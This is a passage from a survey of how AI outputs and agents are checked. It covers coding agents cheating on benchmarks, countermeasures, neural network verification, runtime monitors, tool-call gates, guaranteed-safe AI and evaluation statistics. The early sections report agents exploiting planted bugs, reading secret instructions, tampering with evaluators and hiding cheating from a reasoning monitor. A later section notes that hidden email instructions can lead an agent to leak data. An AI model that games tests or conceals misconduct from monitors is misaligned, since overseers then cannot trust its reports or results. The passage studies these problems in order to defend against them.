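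A model that rarely cheats in one setting may cheat often in another. In Roth and colleagues' games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden file with the solution but exploited a planted software bug in 28% of its trials. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in only 10% of trials but read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the task determines whether agents cheat and the model determines how. Part of the evidence comes from 91 runs in which agents had ten hours to train a small language model for a particular test. The paper's method flagged cheating in 10 of 14 runs on the software function-calling task and in none of 15 on a competition mathematics task. Where cheating was possible, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly wrote training data based on the test questions, while the GPT models usually repeated the same training with different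 random settings and kept the best score.

The first half of that conclusion is too strong. On the tasks where some agent cheated, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances of cheating per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1. The models in Gray Swan's table also all faced the same scenarios. Agents need an opening in the task to cheat, but how often they use it depends heavily on the model.

Cheating can also inflate the scores that developers rely on. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating.

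### How well the countermeasures work

Hidden tests can expose code that fits only the visible tests, but only if the two sets differ enough. Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten tests per problem, drawn at random from the same collection as the visible ones, and three incomplete solutions from Claude Code passed all the hidden tests. SpecBench's hidden tests found much more of this kind of code because they use the features together.

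Hidden tests also lose their value if the agent sees their results. An agent that can submit repeatedly and learn which hidden tests failed is in the same position as the one in the right-hand column of the first table. Just telling the agent that hidden tests exist may help, though the evidence here is a single anecdote. Luu, in *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search program against a public benchmark. The program was heavily overfitted until the agent learned about a held-out benchmark, after which the program did tolerably on both.

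Protected test files prevent tampering if the checker is isolated from the agent. In the Qwen Team's training environment, which already had some protection, runs that interfered with the evaluation software passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Runs that retrieved a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and agents may tamper because they are already failing. But protected test files can't stop an agent from copying an answer or writing special cases into its own code, which is where the cheats in Vaid's experiments were.

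Instructions can reduce cheating, but they don't eliminate it. Kouremetis told agents to work honestly, then listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Roth and colleagues also found less cheating, but still some, after an explicit ban.

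**A permitted way to report an impossible task** gives the agent an honest alternative to passing. Vaid's agents had this option and many cheated anyway, so it works only if the model is inclined to use it. Training could encourage this by rewarding correct reports. Suppose a pass scores 1 point and a correct report scores 0.2. If cheating is never caught, it also scores 1, so the agent does better by cheating than by reporting. If reviewers catch half the cheats and score each of those −1, cheating averages 0 and reporting is better. Too large a reward for reporting could lead agents to give up on tasks that are merely hard.

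Vaid also tried adding to the record an admission that the test itself was wrong. GPT-4.1 agents then copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, but GPT-5.6 Luna agents still copied it 81% of the time, down from 95%. Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating more. With one planted cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

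**Varied checks** are harder to satisfy without doing the task. If a checker generates new inputs for each run, stored answers don't help. Freivalds' test similarly depends on a random column that the generator does not have in advance. A second check can also cover a requirement that the first one doesn't test. For example, a speed test alone would accept a compressor that discards the data. When AI agents sped up lean-zip, the compression program with a machine-checked proof, Lean rechecked after each change that decompression restores the original data. Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed a 212 MB test collection in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version in Rust.

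**Reviewing the record of an agent's actions** can reveal how it got its result. Shi and colleagues had a model check each agent's actions against quoted rules. The model flagged 10 of the 11 runs in which the benchmark's auditors had found cheating, and missed the other, whose record did not include the relevant script. It also flagged 13 other runs, which may not be false alarms because the auditors looked for only two kinds of cheating. The method took a median of 652 model calls per run, which Shi and colleagues consider too expensive to use as a training reward.

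Gabor and colleagues detected cheating using only a model that read the finished code. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 caught every known case and raised one false alarm. However, people mainly reviewed solutions that an automated method had flagged, so any cheating that every method missed would probably not have been counted. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the rates from its own automated reviewer as lower bounds for a similar reason. Asking the agent is not a good substitute. All five models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

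Vaid's results suggest removing rejected cheats from a shared record, because many agents were still willing to copy cheats labeled "rejected". Starting a new session may also help. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time within the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

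Changes to training address a model's tendency to cheat. The Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, and monitored the agent's actions for cheating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of issues resolved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share resolved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures imply that the total score fell from about 69% to 61%, so anyone looking only at the tests would have concluded that the model had got worse.

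Monitoring during training can reward concealment. Vaid cites earlier work in which researchers penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. The same can happen when penalties apply only to a model's final actions. A fall in detected cheating is therefore convincing only if a detection method not used in training also shows it.

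### The case against relying on one reward

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can guide coding agents indefinitely. A reward for training has to be scalable (cheap enough to use millions of times), faithful (close to what the user wants) and robust (hard to exploit as the model improves). The Qwen Team finds that the usual choices each lack one of these:

| Check | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
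|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes | Covers only a thin layer of what the user wants | Relatively |
| Model judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger generator can exploit it |
| Expert reviewer | No | Yes | Yes |

The Qwen Team argues that developers must keep rebuilding the checker as the generator improves. People can't list everything they want in advance, so any automatic check only approximates their aim, and training then pushes the model towards outputs that pass the check without meeting that aim. A reward can also become useless without any cheating, because once nearly every output passes, it no longer separates better work from worse.

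Its own system uses different checks for each kind of work. For software issues, it uses tests along with the filtering and monitoring described above. For web pages, longer code could fool a judge that only read the source, so the team built one that operates the page in a browser. The team also trained on user feedback, which raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points. For long projects, where no test suite covers the whole specification, an agent inspects the finished code. Training data selected by this agent worked better than a random sample.

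These experiments support using several checks and revising them, but they don't establish that every fixed reward must fail. The paper's appeal to Rice's theorem adds little, because a checker can require a proof along with the code. When the specification is complete, as for a matrix product or a theorem that the generator cannot rewrite, a sound check stays sound however capable the generator becomes.

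The argument is much stronger for ordinary software, where people often notice a requirement only after something violates it. The requirement that a database keep its data is easy to write down and test, but apparently nobody had thought to do so before the agent stopped storing data.

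## Guarantees about the model itself and the actions it may take

The checks described so far apply to outputs a model has already produced. Engineers can also seek guarantees in advance, either by proving a property of the neural network itself for a whole range of inputs or by limiting the actions it can take without proving anything about the network.

### Proving a property for a region of inputs

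A neural network is a long calculation with fixed numbers, called parameters, so we can prove properties of it as we can for any other program. The usual property is that the output meets some condition for every input in a given region.

Suppose the online shop uses a tiny network to flag suspicious orders. It takes the order's value $x_1$ and a score for the customer's record $x_2$, both scaled from 0 to 1, and computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. The shop flags an order if the result is above 0.55, and wants to know whether any order with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.2 can be flagged.

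The difference is smallest when $x_1$ is as small and $x_2$ as large as possible, and largest in the opposite case:

$$0.4 - 0.2 \;\le\; x_1 - x_2 \;\le\; 0.6 - 0.1$$

The difference therefore lies in $[0.2, 0.5]$. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the output lies in the same range, and the shop never flags an order in this region. Two subtractions are enough to check every input in the region. In a larger network, a tool repeats this for each unit, layer by layer, using the ranges from one layer as the inputs to the next.

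These interval bounds always contain the true values, but they can be much too wide. Suppose two units both pass on $x$, which lies in $[0.4, 0.6]$, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0. The interval method gives $[0.4-0.6,\ 0.6-0.4] = [-0.2, 0.2]$, because it treats the two copies of $x$ as if they could differ. A tool using these bounds could not prove that the result stays below 0.1, which is a false rejection. In a deep network, this imprecision builds up from layer to layer.

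One remedy is to carry formulas through the network as well as ranges, so that $x - x$ cancels. ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend. If its input $z$ can range from −1 to 1, the tool encloses the bend between straight lines, for example 0 below and $(z+1)/2$ above. The upper line is exact at both ends but gives 0.5 at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0.

Another remedy is to split the problem into cases. Splitting the range of $x$ in half narrows the bounds on $x - x$ to $[-0.1, 0.1]$. But a small colour image has 3,072 input numbers, and halving the range of each would create $2^{3072}$ cases. Tools often split on a unit instead, treating $z \le 0$ and $z \ge 0$ separately, because ReLU is a straight line in each. Fifty such splits could still produce $2^{50}$ cases, about a quadrillion, so tools use a method called branch and bound, which splits a case only when its bounds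 are too loose to settle the question.

### The scale that current tools reach

Developers of these tools compare them every year at VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 3,373 questions in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, settled 3,108. A deliberately simple tool that searched for counterexamples and computed bounds, without splitting the problem into smaller cases, settled 1,551.

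The table shows some of the networks.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input numbers | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 |

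The largest network's size is a little misleading, because some of its 18 questions let only a single pixel vary. The ViT networks are a better guide to how hard language models would be to verify, since both are transformers. The ViT networks have two or three layers, and the question is whether changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range can change the label. Leading language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, millions of times as many as these networks.

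Most of the image questions are also local, since each concerns small changes to one picture. A proof for one picture doesn't apply to any other, and even local proofs can take a lot of computing time. In a separate test, α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about networks trained to be easy to verify, and it ran out of time on 2,994. One of these networks classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the tool could prove the answer both correct and stable for only 66.0%.

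Language models are hard to verify partly because of their size and partly because no simple region of numbers covers every way of asking a question, as one does for small changes to a picture. To approximate such a region, the safeNLP benchmark's developers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing the results. A tool then tries to prove that a small classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording can fall outside the box.

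Users also have to trust the verification tool. One tool in the competition gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no equally easy way to check a claim that a property has been proved. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs, much as certifying algorithms output witnesses. Many tools also reason about exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones, so the two can give different results near a boundary.

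### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

Verification tools usually treat a network's parameters as arbitrary numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) examines whether this understanding can shorten proofs about a network's performance.

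Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all $64^4$ possible lists, about 16.8 million. The simplest proof is to run the model on every list, which gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. This works only because the task is tiny. For 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences.

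Inspection showed that the models find the largest number in two steps. They give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and then copy the number that receives the most attention. The order of the list has little effect.

The model combines the numbers in a list through a weighted average, which cannot be worse than the worst of the things averaged. Gross and colleagues used this to show that the model is right on a list if it is right on certain simpler lists built from the same numbers. Each simpler list contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof then has to examine roughly $64^3$ combinations instead of $64^4$ lists, and it can assume the worst order for each.

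Even shorter proofs put numbers that are well below the largest into groups and assume the worst member of each group. The table gives average results for four of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
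| The same, with looser bounds on sums | 2 million | 34.9% |

The models' real accuracy is the same in every row, but the shorter proofs establish less of it because they replace exact calculations with worst-case assumptions. The last two rows differ for the same reason that the bound on $x - x$ was loose: when two effects depend on the same number, finding the worst case of each separately can assume two different values for that number. The 70.2% proof avoids some of this looseness by moving most of the shared dependence into one of the two terms before minimising.

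Understanding the model also affects how tight a bound a proof of a given length can give. Some of the proofs approximate the model's attention by a single pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. The closer a model came to following only that pattern, the higher the accuracy these proofs could guarantee.

The main obstacle was what the researchers could not explain. For example, if a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each randomly +0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 0.1 in size, but a proof that has no information about the signs must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors mostly cancel out. If so, the method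 will work poorly on deeper models even when researchers understand most of what those models do.

Gross and colleagues repeated the work on 604 more models that handled lists of other lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues, that use the method, and recommends it for grading explanations of neural networks. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof, while a vague or wrong one should give a poor bound. Grading explanations this way is valuable even if nobody ever proves the accuracy of a large model. Gross and colleagues also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of how errors typically combine, which might scale better but would no longer give a strict guarantee.

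### Limiting actions and leaving the model unproved

Runtime assurance uses a small trusted program to monitor the system while it runs and override the network when necessary, so engineers don't have to prove anything about the network itself. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that switches between them.

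Suppose a neural network drives a robot in the shop's warehouse. At 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 1 metre per second every second, the robot needs $2^2/2 = 2$ metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, so it must also allow for what the network could do before the next check. If the network accelerates at its maximum, say 1 metre per second every second, the robot covers 0.205 metres in that time and reaches 2.1 metres per second. It then needs another 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor therefore leaves the network in control only if the nearest obstacle is at least 2.41 metres away. Otherwise the backup controller brakes.

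The proof works like a loop invariant. At every check, the robot has enough room to stop. If the network stays in control, the robot will still have enough room at the next check, whatever the network does. If the backup takes over, it stops the robot within the available room. The proof doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the network can have any number of them.

However, the proof does refer to the brakes, the sensors and the floor. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the 2.41-metre rule no longer prevents a collision. A more cautious rule would help, but the backup would then brake more often and the robot would get less done.

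Shielding applies a similar idea to an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Before the agent starts, a program computes which actions are safe in each situation, and the shield then blocks the rest during training, use or both. The agent can still choose among the safe actions, whereas a Simplex monitor hands control to a different program.

An action can make a failure unavoidable long before the failure happens. Suppose each step, including waiting, uses one unit of the robot's battery, and the robot must never run out away from its charger. If it has six units left and is five steps from the charger, moving one step further leaves it with five units for a six-step journey, so it can no longer get back. To find such situations, the program starts with a list of those that break the rule. It then adds every situation in which all available actions lead to one already on the list, and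 repeats until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that leads to a situation on the list.

This calculation requires a model of how actions change the world, and the number of situations in that model grows very quickly as it becomes more detailed. A shield also doesn't make an agent useful, since a robot that sits on its charger all day still obeys the battery rule.

### Rules for an agent's tool calls

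Software agents act through tool calls, and a harness can check each call with a gate before carrying it out. Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and an agent requests one for an order delivered 45 days ago. The gate reads the delivery date from the database and refuses the request. It must not take the date from the agent, which may be mistaken or may have read a false date in a customer's message. The gates in *NOMOS* (2026) rely only on real tool results and what the user has said, never on the model's own claims, and they run in microseconds without calling a model.

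If nothing blocks the refund, the task can look like a success because the customer has the money and the tool reported no error. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that gates can increase the share of tasks that agents complete correctly. A refused call leaves the database intact, so the agent can still find a permitted solution, while a wrong change may be impossible to undo.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured the effect of such rules on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Each business area has hundreds of lines of written policy on bookings, cancellations, refunds and similar matters. The researchers translated these policies into Datalog, a language for logical rules, and had a monitor enforce them. Agents had the written policy both with and without the monitor, so the comparison shows what enforcement adds to instructions. When agents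 tried to break the enforced rules, the monitor improved compliance without reducing task success. Average running time changed by less than 7%, and the cost of model calls by less than 4%.

Rules that check single tool calls miss harm that comes from a sequence of calls. An instruction hidden in an email might lead an agent to open the customer list and then send a message to an outside address. Each call is ordinary on its own, but together they leak the data. To catch this, a rule needs a record of where the message's text came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested such rules on the records of existing security benchmarks and found that their value depended as much on what the records contained as on what the rule language could express.

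The rules can also be wrong. If someone writes "within 30 days of the order" where the policy says "of delivery", the gate will refuse every valid refund requested more than 30 days after the order. *ToolGuardian* (2026) stresses that deterministic rules do not prove that the policy is complete. It recommends mutation tests and scenarios written by people who did not write the rules. The sandbox must also prevent the agent from bypassing the gate.

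### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach from refund rules to the safety of powerful AI in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a design with three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
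- A **verifier** produces evidence that anyone can audit, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the warehouse robot, the world model would cover its motors and brakes, the floor and the people nearby. The specification might limit the chance of hitting someone to one in a million per hour, and the verifier would have to prove that the robot's controller stays within that limit. The guarantee can be a bound on probability, so the proposal doesn't require certainty. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the network, because the verifier can examine the system's outputs.

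The case for the proposal starts with the limits of testing. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on later use resembling the test conditions, and it may not if attackers look for weaknesses, AI changes the world, or a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI should have to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

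"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A simulator that is learned from data and that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The paper ranks specifications similarly, from the intuitions of human judges up to a complete statement of everything people might want.

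### Objections and replies

**The world may be too complicated to model accurately enough.** Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This guarantee is accurate but may be weak. Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in 1,000 guarantees only a 37% probability of safety. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000.

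They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated harmful plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is only partly convincing, because a harmful plan requires good predictions about one course of action, while a safety guarantee has to cover every relevant effect of anything the system might do. The system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

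Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because people can examine and challenge explicit assumptions, but the resulting guarantee may still be too weak to be useful.

People are especially hard to predict, so the proposal is to list a range of things a person might do and require safety in every case. If the range is wide, the result is overly conservative, like a loose interval bound. For example, a pedestrian could always run into the robot, so a robot that must avoid contact whatever people do may never be allowed to move.

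**Harm may be too hard to define.** Dalrymple and colleagues accept that this is difficult for general-purpose systems, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. They reply that many applications need only a narrow specification, such as traffic rules and collision limits for a car, and that a simpler condition can often replace a vague one. They also suggest combining several specifications, or using neural networks to recognise concepts that nobody can define in logic. Using a neural network brings back part of the original problem, because the guarantee then depends on an unproved network recognising harm correctly.

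**Proofs may take too much work.** The reply in 2024 was that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, and that weaker guarantees would be enough where full proofs weren't feasible. The prediction about AI has turned out largely right for ordinary software, as the proofs about 123 open-source libraries show. Progress on neural networks and physical systems has been slower. One promising method uses certificates, which are functions that are hard to find but easier to check. For example, a function that gives each state of a machine a number that always falls as the machine runs can show that the machine settles down. A neural network can learn such a function, and a tool then has to check it over a whole region of states. VNN-COMP includes checks of this kind, but the networks in its safety certificate benchmark have only about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

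The objections are therefore strongest for a general assistant that deals freely with people and weakest for a system with a narrow job, a well-understood environment and a clear definition of failure.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has spent two years trying to put the proposal into practice, with a budget of £59 million. Dalrymple launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 and is now an adviser. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, directs the programme. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

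In November 2025, the programme stopped developing specialised AI systems. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went instead to tools for writing and checking formal models, specifications and proofs. The programme also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continue, including one on supply chains for medicines.

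Applications now focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use, including code on millions of Android devices. In cybersecurity, the world model is mostly a description of a computer, and many failures have precise definitions.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which ends in 2027, now aims to make society more resilient. Ammann leaves open how quickly these methods can spread from cybersecurity to other fields. Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine carefully.

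## Estimating a system's reliability from repeated trials

A gate can guarantee that an agent never pays a late refund, but estimating how often the agent handles a permitted refund correctly takes repeated trials.

Suppose the online shop tries a support agent on 200 independent customer requests, chosen at random, and it handles 160 correctly. The score of 80% is an estimate of its success rate on all such requests, and another 200 would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between samples. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, it is

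$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it alongside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is about 5.5 points, so it runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Halving the width takes four times as many tasks.

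Suppose a second agent scores 84% on the same 200 requests, 4 points higher than the first. How strongly this suggests that the second agent is better depends on how often the two agents' results differ. If the second succeeds on 10 requests that the first fails, and fails on 2 that the first handles, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points, and the improvement is probably real. If those counts are 30 and 22, the standard error is 3.6 points, and chance could easily explain the difference. Miller therefore recommends comparing two systems task by task, not just by their totals.

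### Why more results can add little evidence

The formula assumes independent tasks, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several of its questions wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

Results from repeated runs of the same task are also correlated. Suppose the shop's agent always handles 150 of the 200 requests, always fails 30, and succeeds half the time on the other 20. Its average is still 80%. Running each request five times produces 1,000 results, but they cover the same 200 requests, and 180 of those give the same result every time.

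How much the extra runs help depends on what the shop wants to know. In NIST's *New Report* (2026), "benchmark accuracy" means the success rate on the tasks in the test, and "generalized accuracy" means the rate on the wider population of similar tasks. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the success rate between tasks, which is 0.135 here, and let $w$ be the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks, which is 0.025. With $N$ tasks and $R$ runs of each, the standard errors are

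$$\text{generalized: } \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + w/R}{N}} \qquad\qquad \text{benchmark: } \sqrt{\frac{w}{RN}}$$

| Standard error, in points | 1 run each | 5 runs each | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| For similar requests in general | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| For these 200 requests | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Treating every run as an independent task | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0 |

With five runs, the last row is wrong for both purposes. It makes the estimate for new requests look twice as precise as it is, and the estimate for these 200 requests look less than half as precise as it is.

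Real models behave much like this example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for the typical model, and by 23% at most. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend running each problem two or three times to measure the variation and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

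Their models ran at a setting that limits randomness, so repetition helped less than it would if results varied more between runs. In Miller's example, where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, repetition can remove up to two-thirds of the variance.

Coding agents' scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Scores still varied when the models' temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, because the software that runs the models introduces tiny numerical differences. Most runs diverged within the first few percent of their text.

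A 2-point improvement in a single run is therefore weak evidence. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises a calculation that detecting a real gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. These figures are for runs on the same 500 issues, so more runs can't show whether the gain would carry over to other software.

### One success in several attempts, or success every time

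An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts has a $0.9^8$, or 43%, chance of eight successes in a row. Its chance of at least one success in eight attempts is 99.999999%. Researchers often call the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed pass^k, and the probability that at least one succeeds pass@k, or coverage.

pass@k is the relevant measure when a reliable checker can pick out the success, as a proof kernel can. pass^k matters more for a support agent that hundreds of customers will ask for the same thing, with nobody checking the result. (The steps within one long task compound in the same way, but here each attempt is a whole task.)

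One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, those last two figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some issues nearly every time and others almost never.

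The 43% figure likewise assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. It is the lowest possible figure for an agent with that average. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest also averages 90%, but it succeeds in all eight trials on 90% of tasks. Testers therefore can't calculate pass^k from an average score and have to measure it by repeating each task.

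### Four dimensions of agent reliability

Two agents with the same average can also fail in different ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define four dimensions of reliability, covered by twelve measures that each run from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
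|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence indicates when it is right | Confidence from 0 to 100, given by the agent after each task |
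| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Violations found and graded by GPT-4o in the record of each run |

The outcome consistency of a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that task, and the overall score is the mean over tasks. A task with $p = 0.5$ scores 0. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores $0.6^2 = 0.36$, while an agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, although both have 80% accuracy. The second agent is easier to manage because its operators can learn which tasks not to give it.

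The score can mislead when each task is run only a few times. With five runs, the first agent would average about 0.49, because it would succeed all five times on a third of the tasks by luck. The score also counts constant failure as consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the scores, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen. The formula in the February version of the paper wrongly gave zero to every task with mixed results, so that version's consistency scores were too low.

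Predictability has two parts. Calibration means that when an agent reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Discrimination means that it reports more confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone decide which results to check. The overall predictability score combines the two parts. It is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Reporting 90% gives a squared gap of 0.01 if the agent succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

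Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The second was τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, from which they left out 24 of the 50 tasks because those tasks had errors.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both since superseded, were more accurate than their predecessors on GAIA but no more reliable.

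Calibration improved noticeably, but discrimination did not improve on GAIA, and for some of the newest models it got worse. Agents coped well with failed tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions lowered some models' accuracy. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

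The conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy is weaker than it appears, because the two scores use different scales. On the Princeton tracker, the lowest-ranked agent has 16.7% accuracy and a reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked has 74.6% and 0.87. Between these two agents, the gap to a perfect score shrinks by 70% for accuracy and 58% for reliability, so the gains are closer than the raw differences. The τ-bench results are also imprecise, because with 26 tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and repeated runs do little to reduce it. The lack of progress on GAIA is better evidence, though each benchmark used only one agent harness.

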